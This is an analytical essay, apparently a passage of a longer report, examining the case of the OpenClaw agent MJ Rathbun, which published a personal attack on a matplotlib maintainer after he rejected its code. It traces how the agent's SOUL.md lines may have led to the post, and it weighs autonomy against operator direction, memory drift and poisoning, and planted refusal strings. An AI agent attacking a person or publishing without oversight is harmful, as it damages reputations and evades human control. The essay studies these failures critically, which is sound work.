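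The speed of the response supports him. Ars took the article down in under two hours and apologised within two days. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* praised both the site and the reporter for their openness. Still, the process depended on favourable circumstances and left some of the damage in place:

- The man whom Ars had misquoted read the article himself, and he had a blog that journalists were already following. Someone with no audience might have waited much longer for a correction.
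- Ars already had a rule against unlabelled AI material. The rule gave Fisher something to enforce afterwards, but it did not keep the quotations out.
- The retraction notice said only that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh reported that some people had already taken this to mean that the story of the agent was untrue, and he asked Ars to restore the text and state exactly what was wrong with it.
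- The third-party copy was still online at the end of March with the false quotations intact.

Shambaugh's contrast between Ars and the agent holds up if the publisher must be identifiable and also have something to lose. On 14 February the website atoms.dev published *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (2026), an apparently machine-written article in which the blogger behind theshamblog.com has a personal AI assistant named Sham that publishes a hit piece about him on his own blog. Anyone can see which site published the article, but a site with no reputation for reporting loses little by getting a story wrong.

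### What hiring software and chatbots might repeat

Shambaugh worried less about people reading the attack post than about AI systems reading it. He thought a person would probably be confused and ask him about it, or look at GitHub. In a passage quoted in AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?*, he asked what would happen when a future employer had ChatGPT review his application. ChatGPT might find the post, "sympathize with a fellow AI" and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite.

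The worry doesn't depend on the sympathy, which is speculative. A chatbot that summarises web search results could repeat the accusation simply because the page mentions his name. Financial Express noted in March that the post was still online and that search engines could index it.

It is less clear how often employers would run such a search. The Preamble's *Is AI Making Hiring Less Fair?* cites a World Economic Forum figure that nearly 90% of companies use AI for a first assessment of applicants. The article lists keyword scans of résumés, personality tests, games and online interviews, none of which would turn up a blog post. The risk to Shambaugh comes from software that searches the web for candidates, or from a recruiter who types his name into a chatbot, and the 90% figure doesn't measure either.

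Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the case. He reported that safety filters often cut the conversation off, and he credited this to the AI companies regulating themselves. Two readers suggested another cause for the refusals by Anthropic's Claude. Visitors had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a special string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue, so Claude would stop as soon as it browsed there. This would not explain refusals by other companies' chatbots. It also doesn't obviously explain why Edwards's tool failed, since that tool was working from Shambaugh's blog, so content filters may also have played a part.

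Shambaugh published neither the conversations nor a count, so readers can't tell from his test how chatbots describe him when they answer. A refusal avoids repeating the accusation but gives the person asking no correct information. After one chatbot refused, Edwards turned to a second, which led to the false quotations.

### Did Shambaugh make the attack famous himself?

The commenter nstp, responding to Shambaugh's second account of the incident, invoked the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it. In nstp's view, Shambaugh had argued with a computer program in public, and people would now remember him for that.

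The objection is right that the wider coverage came through Shambaugh, though the agent had already drawn a crowd to the pull request on its own. Willison linked to Shambaugh's account on 12 February, and 404 Media's reporter learned of the case from Shambaugh's blog. A week later, the security expert Bruce Schneier shared Shambaugh's summary in his post *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), along with a link to a Wall Street Journal article. Without Shambaugh's account, far fewer people would probably have heard of the accusations.

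The maintainer published his reply because the attack post was already public and he could not take it down. He wrote that he spent hours that same day drafting it, to establish "a strong counter-narrative" before the agent's version took hold. He wanted people who found the accusation to find his answer too, whereas the Streisand effect concerns people who want to keep something hidden. Silence might have worked if nobody searched for his name, but an employer who did could have found only the agent's version. Given that risk, publishing was reasonable, even though it brought the attack more readers. He judged that it had worked, "for now". He also acknowledged that he had an advantage because he recognised the author as an AI agent at once, knew how such software worked, and had time to respond.

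His account also shaped what others believed about the agent. The account's summary said the agent had acted "autonomously", though he did not yet know who ran it or what instructions it had. *When Bots Byte Back*, a sympathetic newsletter article, repeated as fact that no human had directed the attack, and misreported matplotlib's 130 million monthly downloads as 130 million developers. Techdirt said the reverse, that a coder had his agent create the smear campaign. 404 Media was more careful and wrote that the available information could not settle whether the agent had acted alone or a person was posing as an agent. The AI Incident Database's title for the case likewise said that the agent "Allegedly Published" the post.

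Shambaugh's version has remained the more prominent one in at least some places. Matias linked to Shambaugh's first account when asking in November 2026 whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment.

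## The operator's account and the agent's instructions

About a week after the attack, the person who ran MJ Rathbun posted an unsigned statement on the agent's blog. *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, by bb88, preserves its opening, in which the operator claims to be "a human typing this post", declines to give a name, and refers to "the last two weeks or so" with the agent. That roughly fits the GitHub account's creation date of 31 January. Shambaugh reprinted much of the rest, together with the agent's SOUL.md, in a fourth account that the AI Incident Database also keeps. He had asked for the file and the name of the model, but received only the file.

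### How the operator ran the agent

The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. MJ Rathbun was to be an "autonomous scientific coder" that found bugs, fixed them and opened pull requests. The operator also thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment", but Shambaugh's excerpts contain no way of measuring the result and no plan for ending the experiment. The maintainers who had to review the agent's changes had not agreed to take part.

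The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one it ran on, and it had its own accounts. This kept the operator's personal data out of reach if the agent misbehaved or if a stranger took control of it through prompt injection. The setup did not protect the people the agent might write about, because the agent still had an internet connection, a GitHub account and a blog.

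The operator gave "very little guidance" from day to day. They had told the agent to create and manage its own cron tasks for checking mentions on GitHub, finding projects, copying them, making changes, opening pull requests and answering issues. The agent therefore largely set its own schedule, and it could answer a maintainer's comment before the operator knew about the comment.

The operator also told the agent to build a website with Quarto, a program that turns text files into web pages, and to post often about its work, reflect on improvements and document its dealings on GitHub. The operator preferred reading the blog to receiving messages, so MJ Rathbun's status reports were public. Its instructions covered writing up a dispute with a maintainer. This makes it less strange that *Two Hours of War*, a polemic, takes the form of a work log, which is normal in a report to a boss.

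The operator described their messages to the agent as "five to ten word replies". Typical ones were "what code did you fix?", "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent told them about a comment on a pull request, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was therefore consulting the operator at least sometimes. The operator could have approved or stopped its replies at those points, but instead told it to stop asking. If the agent saved that preference in its notes, later sessions would have started with it.

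### A denial with a word missing

The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile and denied reviewing the post before it went up. Between these two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, that is an admission that the operator dictated the response.

The wording is very probably a slip for "did not tell". The clauses on both sides are denials, an admission would more naturally use "and" than "or", and the messages the operator reports all leave the response to the agent. Shambaugh took the passage as a denial, and The Decoder's *the operator behind the ai agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that he believes it. The archived copy has the same wording, but it reproduces Shambaugh's text, so it cannot show whether the operator left out "not" or the word was lost in copying. With "not" restored, the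 passage is a clear denial, but it comes from an anonymous person who released no logs of their messages to the agent.

### The correction and the shutdown

After the link to the attack post appeared on the pull request, the agent messaged the operator about the negative feedback. The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional". The agent also said in its GitHub comments that corrective guidance came only after the incident. The operator's message may have contributed to the apology of 11 February, but the apology also followed Shambaugh's long reply. Nobody can separate the two influences without knowing when the operator's messages were sent.

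By the operator's account, the correction didn't mention the post, and the agent left the post online. The correction also doesn't appear in the version of SOUL.md that the operator later released, which has no line about professional conduct. The agent's tone changed for a while. In *Navigating Open Source as an AI Assistant*, dated 12 February, Rathbun (2026) wrote that some people in open source were unhappy to see it and that a few were "outright hostile", and added, "I've learned to sit with that." The agent also conceded that open source had "always been human-first". If SOUL.md was much the same when the agent wrote each post, the file alone cannot account for the tone. The feedback, the agent's notes or a change of model could each have softened it.

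The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. Shambaugh guesses that they saw the story spread and were too interested in how the experiment would turn out to stop it. They almost certainly knew about the trouble, because the agent had told them about the reaction and had described its "counterattack" on the blog they used to follow its work. Their apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh, who had already described the harm at length, called the apology half-hearted.

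Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account so that a public record would survive. The agent published a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which gave more of its configuration. By the day before Shambaugh's fourth account of the incident appeared, crabby-rathbun was no longer active on GitHub. Outsiders can observe only that the account is inactive. An OpenClaw agent's character and memory are stored as files in a folder, so an operator who still has the folder can start the agent again under another name.

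### SOUL.md beside the default

MJ Rathbun's file is recognisably an edited version of the standard SOUL.md that OpenClaw supplies. The standard text exists in several wordings. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md* and *SOUL.md template* differ from each other, and neither is dated. MJ Rathbun's file is closer to a longer wording in rustyclaw_core's *soul.rs*, the source code of another program that adapted the default. Both include a sentence comparing "an assistant with no personality" to a search engine, and that sentence is shorter on OpenClaw's own page. azcomputerguru's *SOUL.md* (2026), which a user saved on 25 March and seems not to have altered, also has the longer wording. Small differences in phrasing are therefore weak evidence of editing, so the table compares the substance.

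| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | Rewritten |
| Answering | Be "genuinely helpful"; skip "Great question!" | "Just answer"; skip the same phrase | Helpfulness dropped |
| Opinions | "Have opinions" | "Have strong opinions"; "Stop hedging" | Strengthened |
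| Finding things out | Read, check the context and search before asking | The same steps, with a swear word | Kept |
| Conflict | No such line | "Don't stand down"; "Push back when necessary" | Added |
| Criticism | No such line | "Call things out"; "no sugarcoating" | Added |
| Speech | No such line | "Champion Free Speech" | Added |
| Public actions | Take care with emails, tweets and anything public | No such line | Missing |
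| Limits | A section called "Boundaries" | A section called "The Only Real Rule" | Replaced |
| Memory | Update the file as you learn who you are | The same invitation | Kept |

The file also has new lines on being brief, being funny and swearing "when it lands". Some of the additions are close to OpenClaw's official guide to writing the file, which recommends rules such as calling out bad ideas early and staying concise. OpenClaw gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule because such rules produce "mush". In their one correction after the attack, the operator asked for more or less what the guide advises leaving out. OpenClaw also warns that an agent which replies in public needs a tone that "fits the room", but MJ Rathbun's file has no such warning.

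MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md lacks the default's rule that the agent should be bold with internal actions, such as reading and organising, and careful with external ones, such as an attack on a named person. It also lacks a section on boundaries, which is in the official template according to ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*. Since OpenClaw's versions are undated, it isn't certain that the agent's first SOUL.md contained the rule on external actions. If it did, the operator or the agent removed it.

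Keeping the rule might not have been enough to prevent the attack post. In OpenClaw's other wording, the agent should check before public actions "nobody asked for", but this operator had asked for frequent blog posts about GitHub, so a model could treat the attack as an ordinary requested post.

### From the file to the attack post

Shambaugh found it easy to see how lines like these could lead to the post. A plausible path, using the instructions in the file and the operator's standing orders, runs as follows:

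1. A scheduled check of GitHub mentions puts Shambaugh's closing comment into the model's input, where SOUL.md already is.
2. The model takes up "If you're right, you're right!" and has to judge whether it is right. The comment names no fault in the code, so it can easily conclude that it is. The next sentence in the file is about not letting humans or AI "bully or intimidate you", which offers a hostile reading of a routine refusal.
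3. Under "Be resourceful", the agent looks for context and searches Shambaugh's record of contributions.
4. "Stop hedging" and "Commit to a take" favour assertion over doubt. The attack post turned a guess about Shambaugh's motives into a flat statement.
5. "Call things out" makes criticism part of the job, and the order to document GitHub activity on the blog provides the place for it. "Champion Free Speech" weakens any reason for holding back, although the First Amendment restricts the American government and gives nobody a claim against a volunteer project.
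6. Having heard "you respond, dont ask me" before, the agent publishes without showing the draft to anyone.

Each step is believable, but knowing the outcome makes the steps easy to connect. The agent dealt with other projects in the same weeks, and Shambaugh knows of no other attack by it. The lines in SOUL.md may have made such a post more likely, though still rare. The agent also did not always follow the file closely. The file lists "Brevity is mandatory" among its core truths, but the attack post was over a thousand words long. Évelyne, a commenter on Shambaugh's fourth account, thought the post was too different from both SOUL.md and the rest of the blog to have come from the agent alone.

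An experiment could test whether MJ Rathbun's instruction file makes an attack more likely. A researcher would give one model the same closed pull request many times, using that file in half the runs and the default file in the other half, and count the attacks in each. Removing one line at a time would then show whether "Don't stand down" matters more than the line about a programming god. The results for that model might not apply to the one that wrote the post.

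### Why "Don't be an asshole" did not stop it

"The Only Real Rule" reads: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." Most people would say that the attack post broke the first part. But the model had to judge that for itself, and it did so based on its own account of the dispute, in which Shambaugh was a prejudiced gatekeeper and the agent was his victim. Someone who believes that will see a public reply as self-defence, and the instruction "Don't stand down" also encourages such a reply.

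The prohibition is also general, while the encouragement around it is more specific. A model can check fairly easily whether a draft hedges or sugarcoats, but whether the draft makes its writer an asshole depends on facts about another person, which the agent had mostly guessed. The privacy half of the rule was also easy to get around, because the agent collected material about Shambaugh that was already on the internet, and a model may not classify repeating it as a leak. The rule then permits everything else, so the file allows nearly any act that the model doesn't recognise as breaking one of the two vague limits.

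OpenClaw does not compare a draft with SOUL.md before the agent publishes it. Nenad N, another commenter on Shambaugh's blog, wrote that the agent's entire safety layer "lived inside that document and nowhere else". He was promoting his own agent software, and he left out the safety training that companies give their models, which also did not prevent the post. Curtis, who was also advertising a product in the comments, described a simpler barrier that would have held the post as a draft until the operator approved it. This would have worked only if the operator read drafts, and their instruction "you respond, dont ask me" suggests that they might have approved them unread.

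### Two accounts of how the file became combative

The operator says they do not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the agent's instruction file or given their current wording. They had connected the agent to Moltbook early on, and they assume its configuration drifted there. Shambaugh also raises a simpler possibility, that the operator wrote the file more or less as published and now has a reason to play down their role.

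This kind of drift can build up through small edits, because each session starts from whatever earlier ones left in SOUL.md. After reading some posts on Moltbook, the agent could change "Have opinions" to "Have strong opinions" one day and add a line about standing firm a few days later. Nothing in the process moves the file back towards the original. The attack came about eleven days after the GitHub account was created, which allows for some 530 sessions at one heartbeat every thirty minutes. If the agent had edited the file in only one session out of fifty, it would have made about ten revisions.

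Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* quotes the security researchers Sailesh Mishra and Sean P. Morgan of Palo Alto, who had already warned that an attacker could plant harmless-looking fragments in an agent's long-term memory and have the agent combine them into instructions later. Drift can happen through the same files without an attacker. Some sites asked agents outright to change their characters. The website of a religion supposedly founded by Moltbook agents, molt.church, had a script that rewrote an agent's SOUL.md with tenets such as "The Soul is Mutable". There is no sign that MJ Rathbun ran the script.

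Shambaugh's evidence for drift includes the default file's invitation to edit it and the many lines that read like AI writing. The grammar also offers some support. Nearly everywhere in the file, "you" means the agent, but in "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", "you" means the user and "I" means the agent. A model adding a description of itself might write that way, but so might an operator who pasted in a line from somewhere else. OpenClaw's guide shows that rules about calling things out were in circulation.

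The evidence points more towards a person as the author of the most combative lines. Shambaugh notes the mistakes in "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment", which language models seldom make. The second mistake is in "Champion Free Speech", one of the two lines whose origin the operator cannot explain. The other is "Don't stand down", the only line with curly apostrophes in the copy of the file on Shambaugh's blog. Shambaugh had noticed that the operator's statement has curly apostrophes while the agent's posts have straight ones, and inferred that the operator had used a word processor. By the same reasoning, a person probably typed or pasted "Don't stand down" into the file. This is not proof, because some models also produce curly apostrophes and the operator kept changing models.

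The file includes an instruction to tell the user about any change to it. If the agent made these edits and followed the instruction, the operator should have heard about them. The agent can't establish who made them either. In "My Internals" it wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." A model that remembers only what is in its notes has no more information about the file's history than any other reader.

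Shambaugh thinks the truth lies between the two accounts. In his view, the operator started the file with several lines, the agent made some edits and additions, and the operator loosely monitored it. That seems right. The opening and the lines on standing firm and free speech are more likely to be the operator's, while some of the lines on manner are more likely to be the agent's or borrowed.

The date of the published version is a problem for both accounts, because the operator released the file about a week after the attack and the agent had been running for most of that time. One of the lessons in *Two Hours of War* was to "fight back". If the agent later added that lesson to SOUL.md, "Don't stand down" would be a result of the attack rather than a cause. An edit history would show when the lines were added, but the operator cannot say when they appeared and so probably did not keep one.

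### No jailbreak, and an unknown model

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training, often with layers of role-play, fake system messages or strings of odd symbols. Shambaugh printed one written for xAI's Grok 2 and pointed out that MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md, a short character description in plain English, uses none of these techniques. He also quoted the blogger Theahura, who called the file "a very tame configuration" and noted that nobody had told the agent to be malicious.

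Theahura is right that the file has no malicious order in it, but "tame" is a little too mild a word for a text that calls the agent a god, tells it to resist humans and has no rule about care in public. The finding covers only the material that the operator and the agent chose to publish. SOUL.md is one of several files that OpenClaw puts into the prompt, and something the agent read on Moltbook or GitHub could have contained an injected instruction. Shambaugh cautions that the configuration in "My Internals" may be incomplete or inaccurate, and the copy of SOUL.md there lacks the last several lines. Still, nothing published so far suggests that anyone had to trick the agent into behaving this way.

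Nobody outside the operator's setup knows which model wrote the attack post. The operator switched between several models from several providers so that, in Shambaugh's paraphrase, no one company had the full picture of what the agent was doing. One company's model might have handled the code change, another's the attack and a third's the apology. The changes of tone between 10 and 12 February could as easily reflect different models reading the same files as one model changing course. Because the model is unknown, the episode is not evidence for or against any particular company's safety training.

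## Whether the agent acted on its own

People who call the attack "autonomous" may mean that software wrote and posted the text, that no human ordered the attack, or that no human had set the agent up in a way that made an attack likely. One of these claims can be true while another is false. If an operator typed "write a post exposing this man" and left the rest to the agent, software would have written the whole attack, but a human would have ordered it. An operator could also give the agent a character that made a quarrel likely without ordering an attack.

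Commentators often failed to distinguish between the claim that the agent could act on its own and the claim that it did. Willison was describing what the agent could do when he wrote on 12 February that it was "autonomous enough" to respond to the closure of its pull request with a blog post. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI systems, goes further and states that the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack. But it also states that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent did so, and observers who don't know why cannot rule out that someone told it to.

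### The 59-hour activity record

In his second account, Shambaugh asked for plots and time-of-day statistics of the agent's GitHub activity. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to make them. Shambaugh built on Lehmann's instructions to collect a fuller dataset, which he published as a download.

According to his third account, MJ Rathbun worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack post 8 hours in. Given Malik's time for the link on GitHub, the run started at about 21:20 UTC on 10 February and ended at about 08:20 UTC on 13 February. The agent would have opened its matplotlib pull request a little over two hours into the run.

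One person could hardly have kept up this activity by hand for two and a half days, so the record is good evidence of automation. It does not show whether the operator ordered the attack, because the operator could have done so in a short private message that left no trace on GitHub. Shambaugh also took the record as good evidence that the agent was "acting autonomously at the time", but wrote that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the post.

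The record of a 59-hour run helps distinguish an agent from a human impostor, but not an agent acting on its own from one under orders. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that all three are equally likely. Suppose also that such a run has a 90% chance of appearing if an agent did the work, with or without orders, and a 5% chance if a human did. After the reader sees the record, the probability of an impostor falls to about 3%, and each of the other two rises to about 49%. More evidence of the same kind would lower the impostor's probability further but leave the other two equal.

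Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have shown when an operator slept. He thought the plot mostly reflected when American users were active, because the agent was often answering other people.

### Shambaugh's explanations and odds

In his fourth account, Shambaugh gave a probability for each of three explanations. The last column leaves out the human impostor and rescales the other two to add up to 100%.

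| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | If an agent was involved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the post, and the operator did not order, review or approve it | 75% | 79% |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | 21% |
| There was no agent, only a human posing as one | 5% | – |

The probability that an agent was involved is therefore 75% + 20% = 95%. If one was, the probability that it acted without direction is 75/95, or about 79%. These figures rest on the judgment of one man, who was the target of the attack but gave reasons on each side.

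The chance that a language model wrote the post is somewhat higher than 95%, because Shambaugh's hypothetical impostor might have got the text from a chatbot rather than typing it.

Shambaugh's 75% estimate for autonomous operation includes cases where the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md, cases where the agent edited itself into that state, and everything in between. It is therefore not the chance that no human was to blame, and he did not estimate how likely each case was. In his second account, he had counted a SOUL.md instruction to retaliate against anyone who crossed the agent as human prompting. Under his later scheme, an operator who wrote "Don't stand down" and then left the agent unsupervised falls under autonomous operation.

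### Evidence about who wrote the text

The agent's posts have the usual marks of machine writing, such as dashes, bold type, headings and an even level of drama. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes, rambles more, and uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones. These differences suggest that a model wrote the attack post and a person wrote the statement. They don't show whether the operator asked for the post, since a model would write in the same style either way.

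Shambaugh also cites the agent's exclusive use of GitHub's command line as evidence that it acted on its own, but a person can type the same commands. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of an online marketplace, notes that a human can use a software key directly, so a post that arrives through a programming channel need not come from an autonomous AI. The study therefore looked for further signs, such as rapid bursts and reused templates. One account had posted 20 job offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. MJ Rathbun's 59-hour run is a similar sign, and is much stronger evidence of automation than the commands.

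Shambaugh also argues that the research and the long posts came too quickly for a human to have done them manually. The strength of this argument depends on how much time passed, and sources disagree about that. By Malik's times, five hours passed between the closing of the pull request and the link to the attack post, enough for an angry person to read someone's GitHub history and write 1,100 words. If it was 30 to 40 minutes, as Longterm Wiki reports, a person working unaided would have struggled to do this.

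### Evidence about whether anyone ordered it

Reaction speed could in principle also help show whether the agent acted alone. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, consider an agent that reacts to an unexpected event faster than a human could write and send an instruction. Such a reaction suggests that no human directed it, but a slower one is inconclusive. Even the shortest interval reported for MJ Rathbun is inconclusive, because an operator could have read Shambaugh's comment and sent an instruction within a few minutes. *No One to Blame* claims that the whole sequence ran too fast for any human oversight to intervene, but none of the reported times supports this. The operator had time to step in, though they may not have been watching.

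*Behind the Prompt* also conjectures that outsiders cannot determine from a single post whether an agent produced it by itself or a human directed it. The supporting argument is that for any post an agent produced by itself, an operator could have written a private instruction that led to exactly the same text, timing, replies and anything else an outsider can observe, so the observations fit both explanations.

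It is a claim about what is possible, and a possible instruction may still be an unlikely one. An operator who had ordered this attack would have needed a motive, and estimates like Shambaugh's depend on how plausible that seems. The evidence he can use for it is mostly about how people behaved:

- The operator denied ordering or reading the post. An operator who had ordered it would probably say the same, so the denial carries little weight. The admission that they told the agent "you respond, dont ask me" is more credible, because it makes them look careless. But it is also convenient, since carelessness is easier to confess than malice.
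- The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that it received guidance only after the matplotlib incident. In the same comment it also said that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh found the whole thing confused.
- The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which Shambaugh thinks is inconsistent with trolling. A troll might also have stopped once the story was big enough.
- The attack post stayed online after the apology, which Shambaugh reads as a sign that no operator was present. By the operator's own account they were present enough to tell the agent to be more professional, so the post stayed up with a human in contact.
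- The operator waited six days to come forward, and did so anonymously. Shambaugh counts this towards an ordered attack, but a merely negligent person who feared the consequences might have done the same.
- Someone created a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN one or two hours after the story took off on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. This gives a possible profit motive. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic strangers were more likely responsible, and he saw little reason for anyone to have expected the post to go viral.

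The agent's comment also conflicts with the operator's statement about its instructions. The operator said that all they told the agent after the bad reception was "you should act more professional". The agent quoted different instructions, to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". The agent may have invented these, or the operator may have given more guidance than they admitted.

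The evidence slightly favours an undirected attack. Most of it fits both accounts, and the main remaining point is that a hostile operator would have had little to gain. On that basis, 60% and 79% are both defensible estimates of the probability that the attack was undirected.

### The sceptics

Daniel Feenberg, a commenter on Schneier's blog, wrote that nobody knows the agent was autonomous "unless we see the prompt". The operator released SOUL.md, but that file is only part of the prompt. The prompt also includes the operator's messages, and the public has seen only the few that the operator chose to quote.

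Évelyne, who thought the attack post too different from the rest of the blog, suggested that a human operator might have been role-playing through the agent. In her account, the operator had invented a character they enjoyed, and contributing to real software made the game more absorbing. Then Shambaugh rejected the character's contribution because it came from an AI agent. An operator who identified with the character would have taken this personally, and could have retaliated through it with a single prompt.

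Her theory explains the wounded tone of the post and gives the operator a motive other than money or publicity. It also fits the 59-hour run, since the agent could have done the routine work before and after the post. Her supporting argument is weaker. She says that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, loses track of much simpler stories, but nobody knows which model wrote the post. The wounded tone also doesn't prove that someone felt wounded, since a language model trained on human writing can produce it.

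### What the Tsinghua study measured

Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University study to support the possibility that a human was posing as the agent. He summarised it as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots, though he said it was unclear whether they were prompting an agent or doing something more manual. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) measured something narrower than his summary describes.

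Li collected posts and comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days and examined the gaps between each agent's posts. Li reasoned that an agent running on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a human prompting it at odd moments would make the intervals uneven. The coefficient of variation (CoV) measures this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours have a mean of 4 hours and a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours also average 4 hours, but their CoV is about 1.4.

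Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts had enough gaps to measure. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 29.9% as mixed and 54.8% as human-influenced. The human-influenced group contains 5,387 agents, just under 10% of all agents in the data. The 54.8% is a share of the more active agents and doesn't directly measure how much of the activity was human-influenced. "Human-influenced" also covers any prompting at irregular times, so it doesn't mean that a person wrote the posts.

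The method has serious problems. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during the study, which put a long gap in the history of every agent that posted both before and after. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the full fourteen days, except during the outage, would have a CoV of 1.02 and count as human-influenced. If it made only ten posts, five on each side of the gap, its CoV would be about 1.5. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing this one.

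Uneven timing can also occur without human intervention. An agent started by a timer may decide not to post. The study that Weidener and colleagues reviewed also casts doubt on the four-hour rhythm itself. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes agents fetching fresh instructions from Moltbook's server each time the timer starts them. It traces large swings in the site's activity to changes in those instructions, which would disturb an agent's rhythm without its operator doing anything. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) also treats regular timing as a sign of automation, but combines it with other features, such as how much an agent's posts vary in length.

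Li could not test the labels on posts known to be human-prompted, and relied mainly on the shutdown to check them. Every agent needed new login credentials afterwards, and 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li took this to mean that human-operated agents returned first, but contradicts this elsewhere by attributing a high share of regular posters after the restart to timer-driven agents that "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged". An early return may only show that an owner renewed a login quickly. The shutdown dates are also unreliable, since the times in the methods section are 68 hours apart, not 44. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

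The study supports the modest claim that people often steered agents that observers thought were acting alone. It should hardly change the odds that MJ Rathbun acted on its own. If anything, the regular intervals that Shambaugh found would count as a sign of autonomy under Li's method. But the method scores an agent's whole history, so if a person had ordered one post among hundreds of automatic actions, the score would barely change.

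### Does the answer matter?

Shambaugh thinks "the exact scenario doesn't matter". If the operator ordered the attack, one person can now harass people with little effort and without being traced, and if nobody ordered it, software attacked someone who had rejected its code. Both threats can exist together, and if an agent can drift into such behaviour by accident, someone could easily produce it on purpose.

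An attack does the same damage to a person's reputation whether the agent acted on its own or its operator ordered it, but the victim still has reason to care which happened. Shambaugh knew that an AI agent had written the rant, so he did not take it for the work of an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically. If the operator had ordered the post out of anger, a hostile human would have been behind it after all.

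A reader called ag objected that it matters a great deal who did it, because blurring the line between what users intend and what AI generates lets people pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent error. The objection is sound whether or not this operator ordered the attack. Ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent, and treating the two alike gives anyone who orders one an easy excuse.

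The answer also changes what the case shows about language models. If the operator asked for the attack, the model complied with a harmful request, and the remedy is to make models better at refusing. If nobody asked for it, the model responded to a routine rejection with a personal attack in the middle of a coding job, and training models to refuse harmful requests might not prevent similar attacks. One study of AI incidents classifies the case as misalignment, which fits only if the attack was not requested. The answer affects how many future cases to expect, too. The number of requested attacks depends on how many people want to make them, while unrequested ones could come from any loosely supervised agent, even if its owner means well.

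Shambaugh argued that the model was at fault in either case, because ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked on their websites. ag replied that anyone requesting the post would have asked for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, not a "manipulative hit piece". A model might well agree to such a harmless-sounding request, so the post doesn't show that the agent's model had unusually weak safety training.

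### The records that would settle it

The most useful record would be the operator's messages to the agent between about 00:20 UTC on 11 February, when Shambaugh closed the pull request, and 05:23 UTC, when the link appeared. Any order or approval would be among them. The agent's session log for the same hours would show what input the model received, including any hidden instruction from a third party, and whether the agent showed anyone a draft. Separately, a dated history of SOUL.md would help establish who made the agent combative.

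OpenClaw stores its data on the user's own machine, so the operator held these records, which may no longer exist. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* quotes a notice on the agent's GitHub profile saying that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", though outsiders cannot verify this either.

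Even if the operator had kept the files, they could have edited them before release. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming the agent to post a unique key from one of its accounts, but posting the key would prove only that the person controls the account. Copies held by others would be better evidence. The companies whose models the agent used received the prompts, and a chat service may still have the operator's messages. Because the operator switched between providers, an investigator might need records from several companies to cover those five hours. The investigator would first have to find out which companies they were.

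## Who is responsible for what the agent published

In their defence, the operator said they had not told the agent to write the attack post and had not read it before it was published. In a statement that Shambaugh reprinted in his fourth account, they described the one time they had mildly corrected the agent and added, "I'm sure the mob expects more, okay I get it." They did not say who else should be held responsible for the post.

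MJ Rathbun also defended its operator. In a GitHub comment reprinted in Shambaugh's third account, which is also in the AI Incident Database, the agent compared the operator to a boss. It wrote that a boss who tells an employee not to do something again "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". Most people would say the opposite, since a warning in advance is a precaution. The agent's claim makes some sense if the boss who gave the warning had foreseen the danger and so could not plead surprise. But a boss who never thought about the danger may be at fault for that.

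The agent also made a better argument in its comment. It wrote that an employer can retrain or dismiss an employee, and asked what an operator can do to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. Kolt (2026) gives this some support by applying the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, to AI agents. Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling such people, through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may work badly on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The threat of dismissal would not deter MJ Rathbun, but its operator had powers that no employer has. They could read and rewrite the agent's memory, withdraw its GitHub credentials, delete its posts and switch off the machine.

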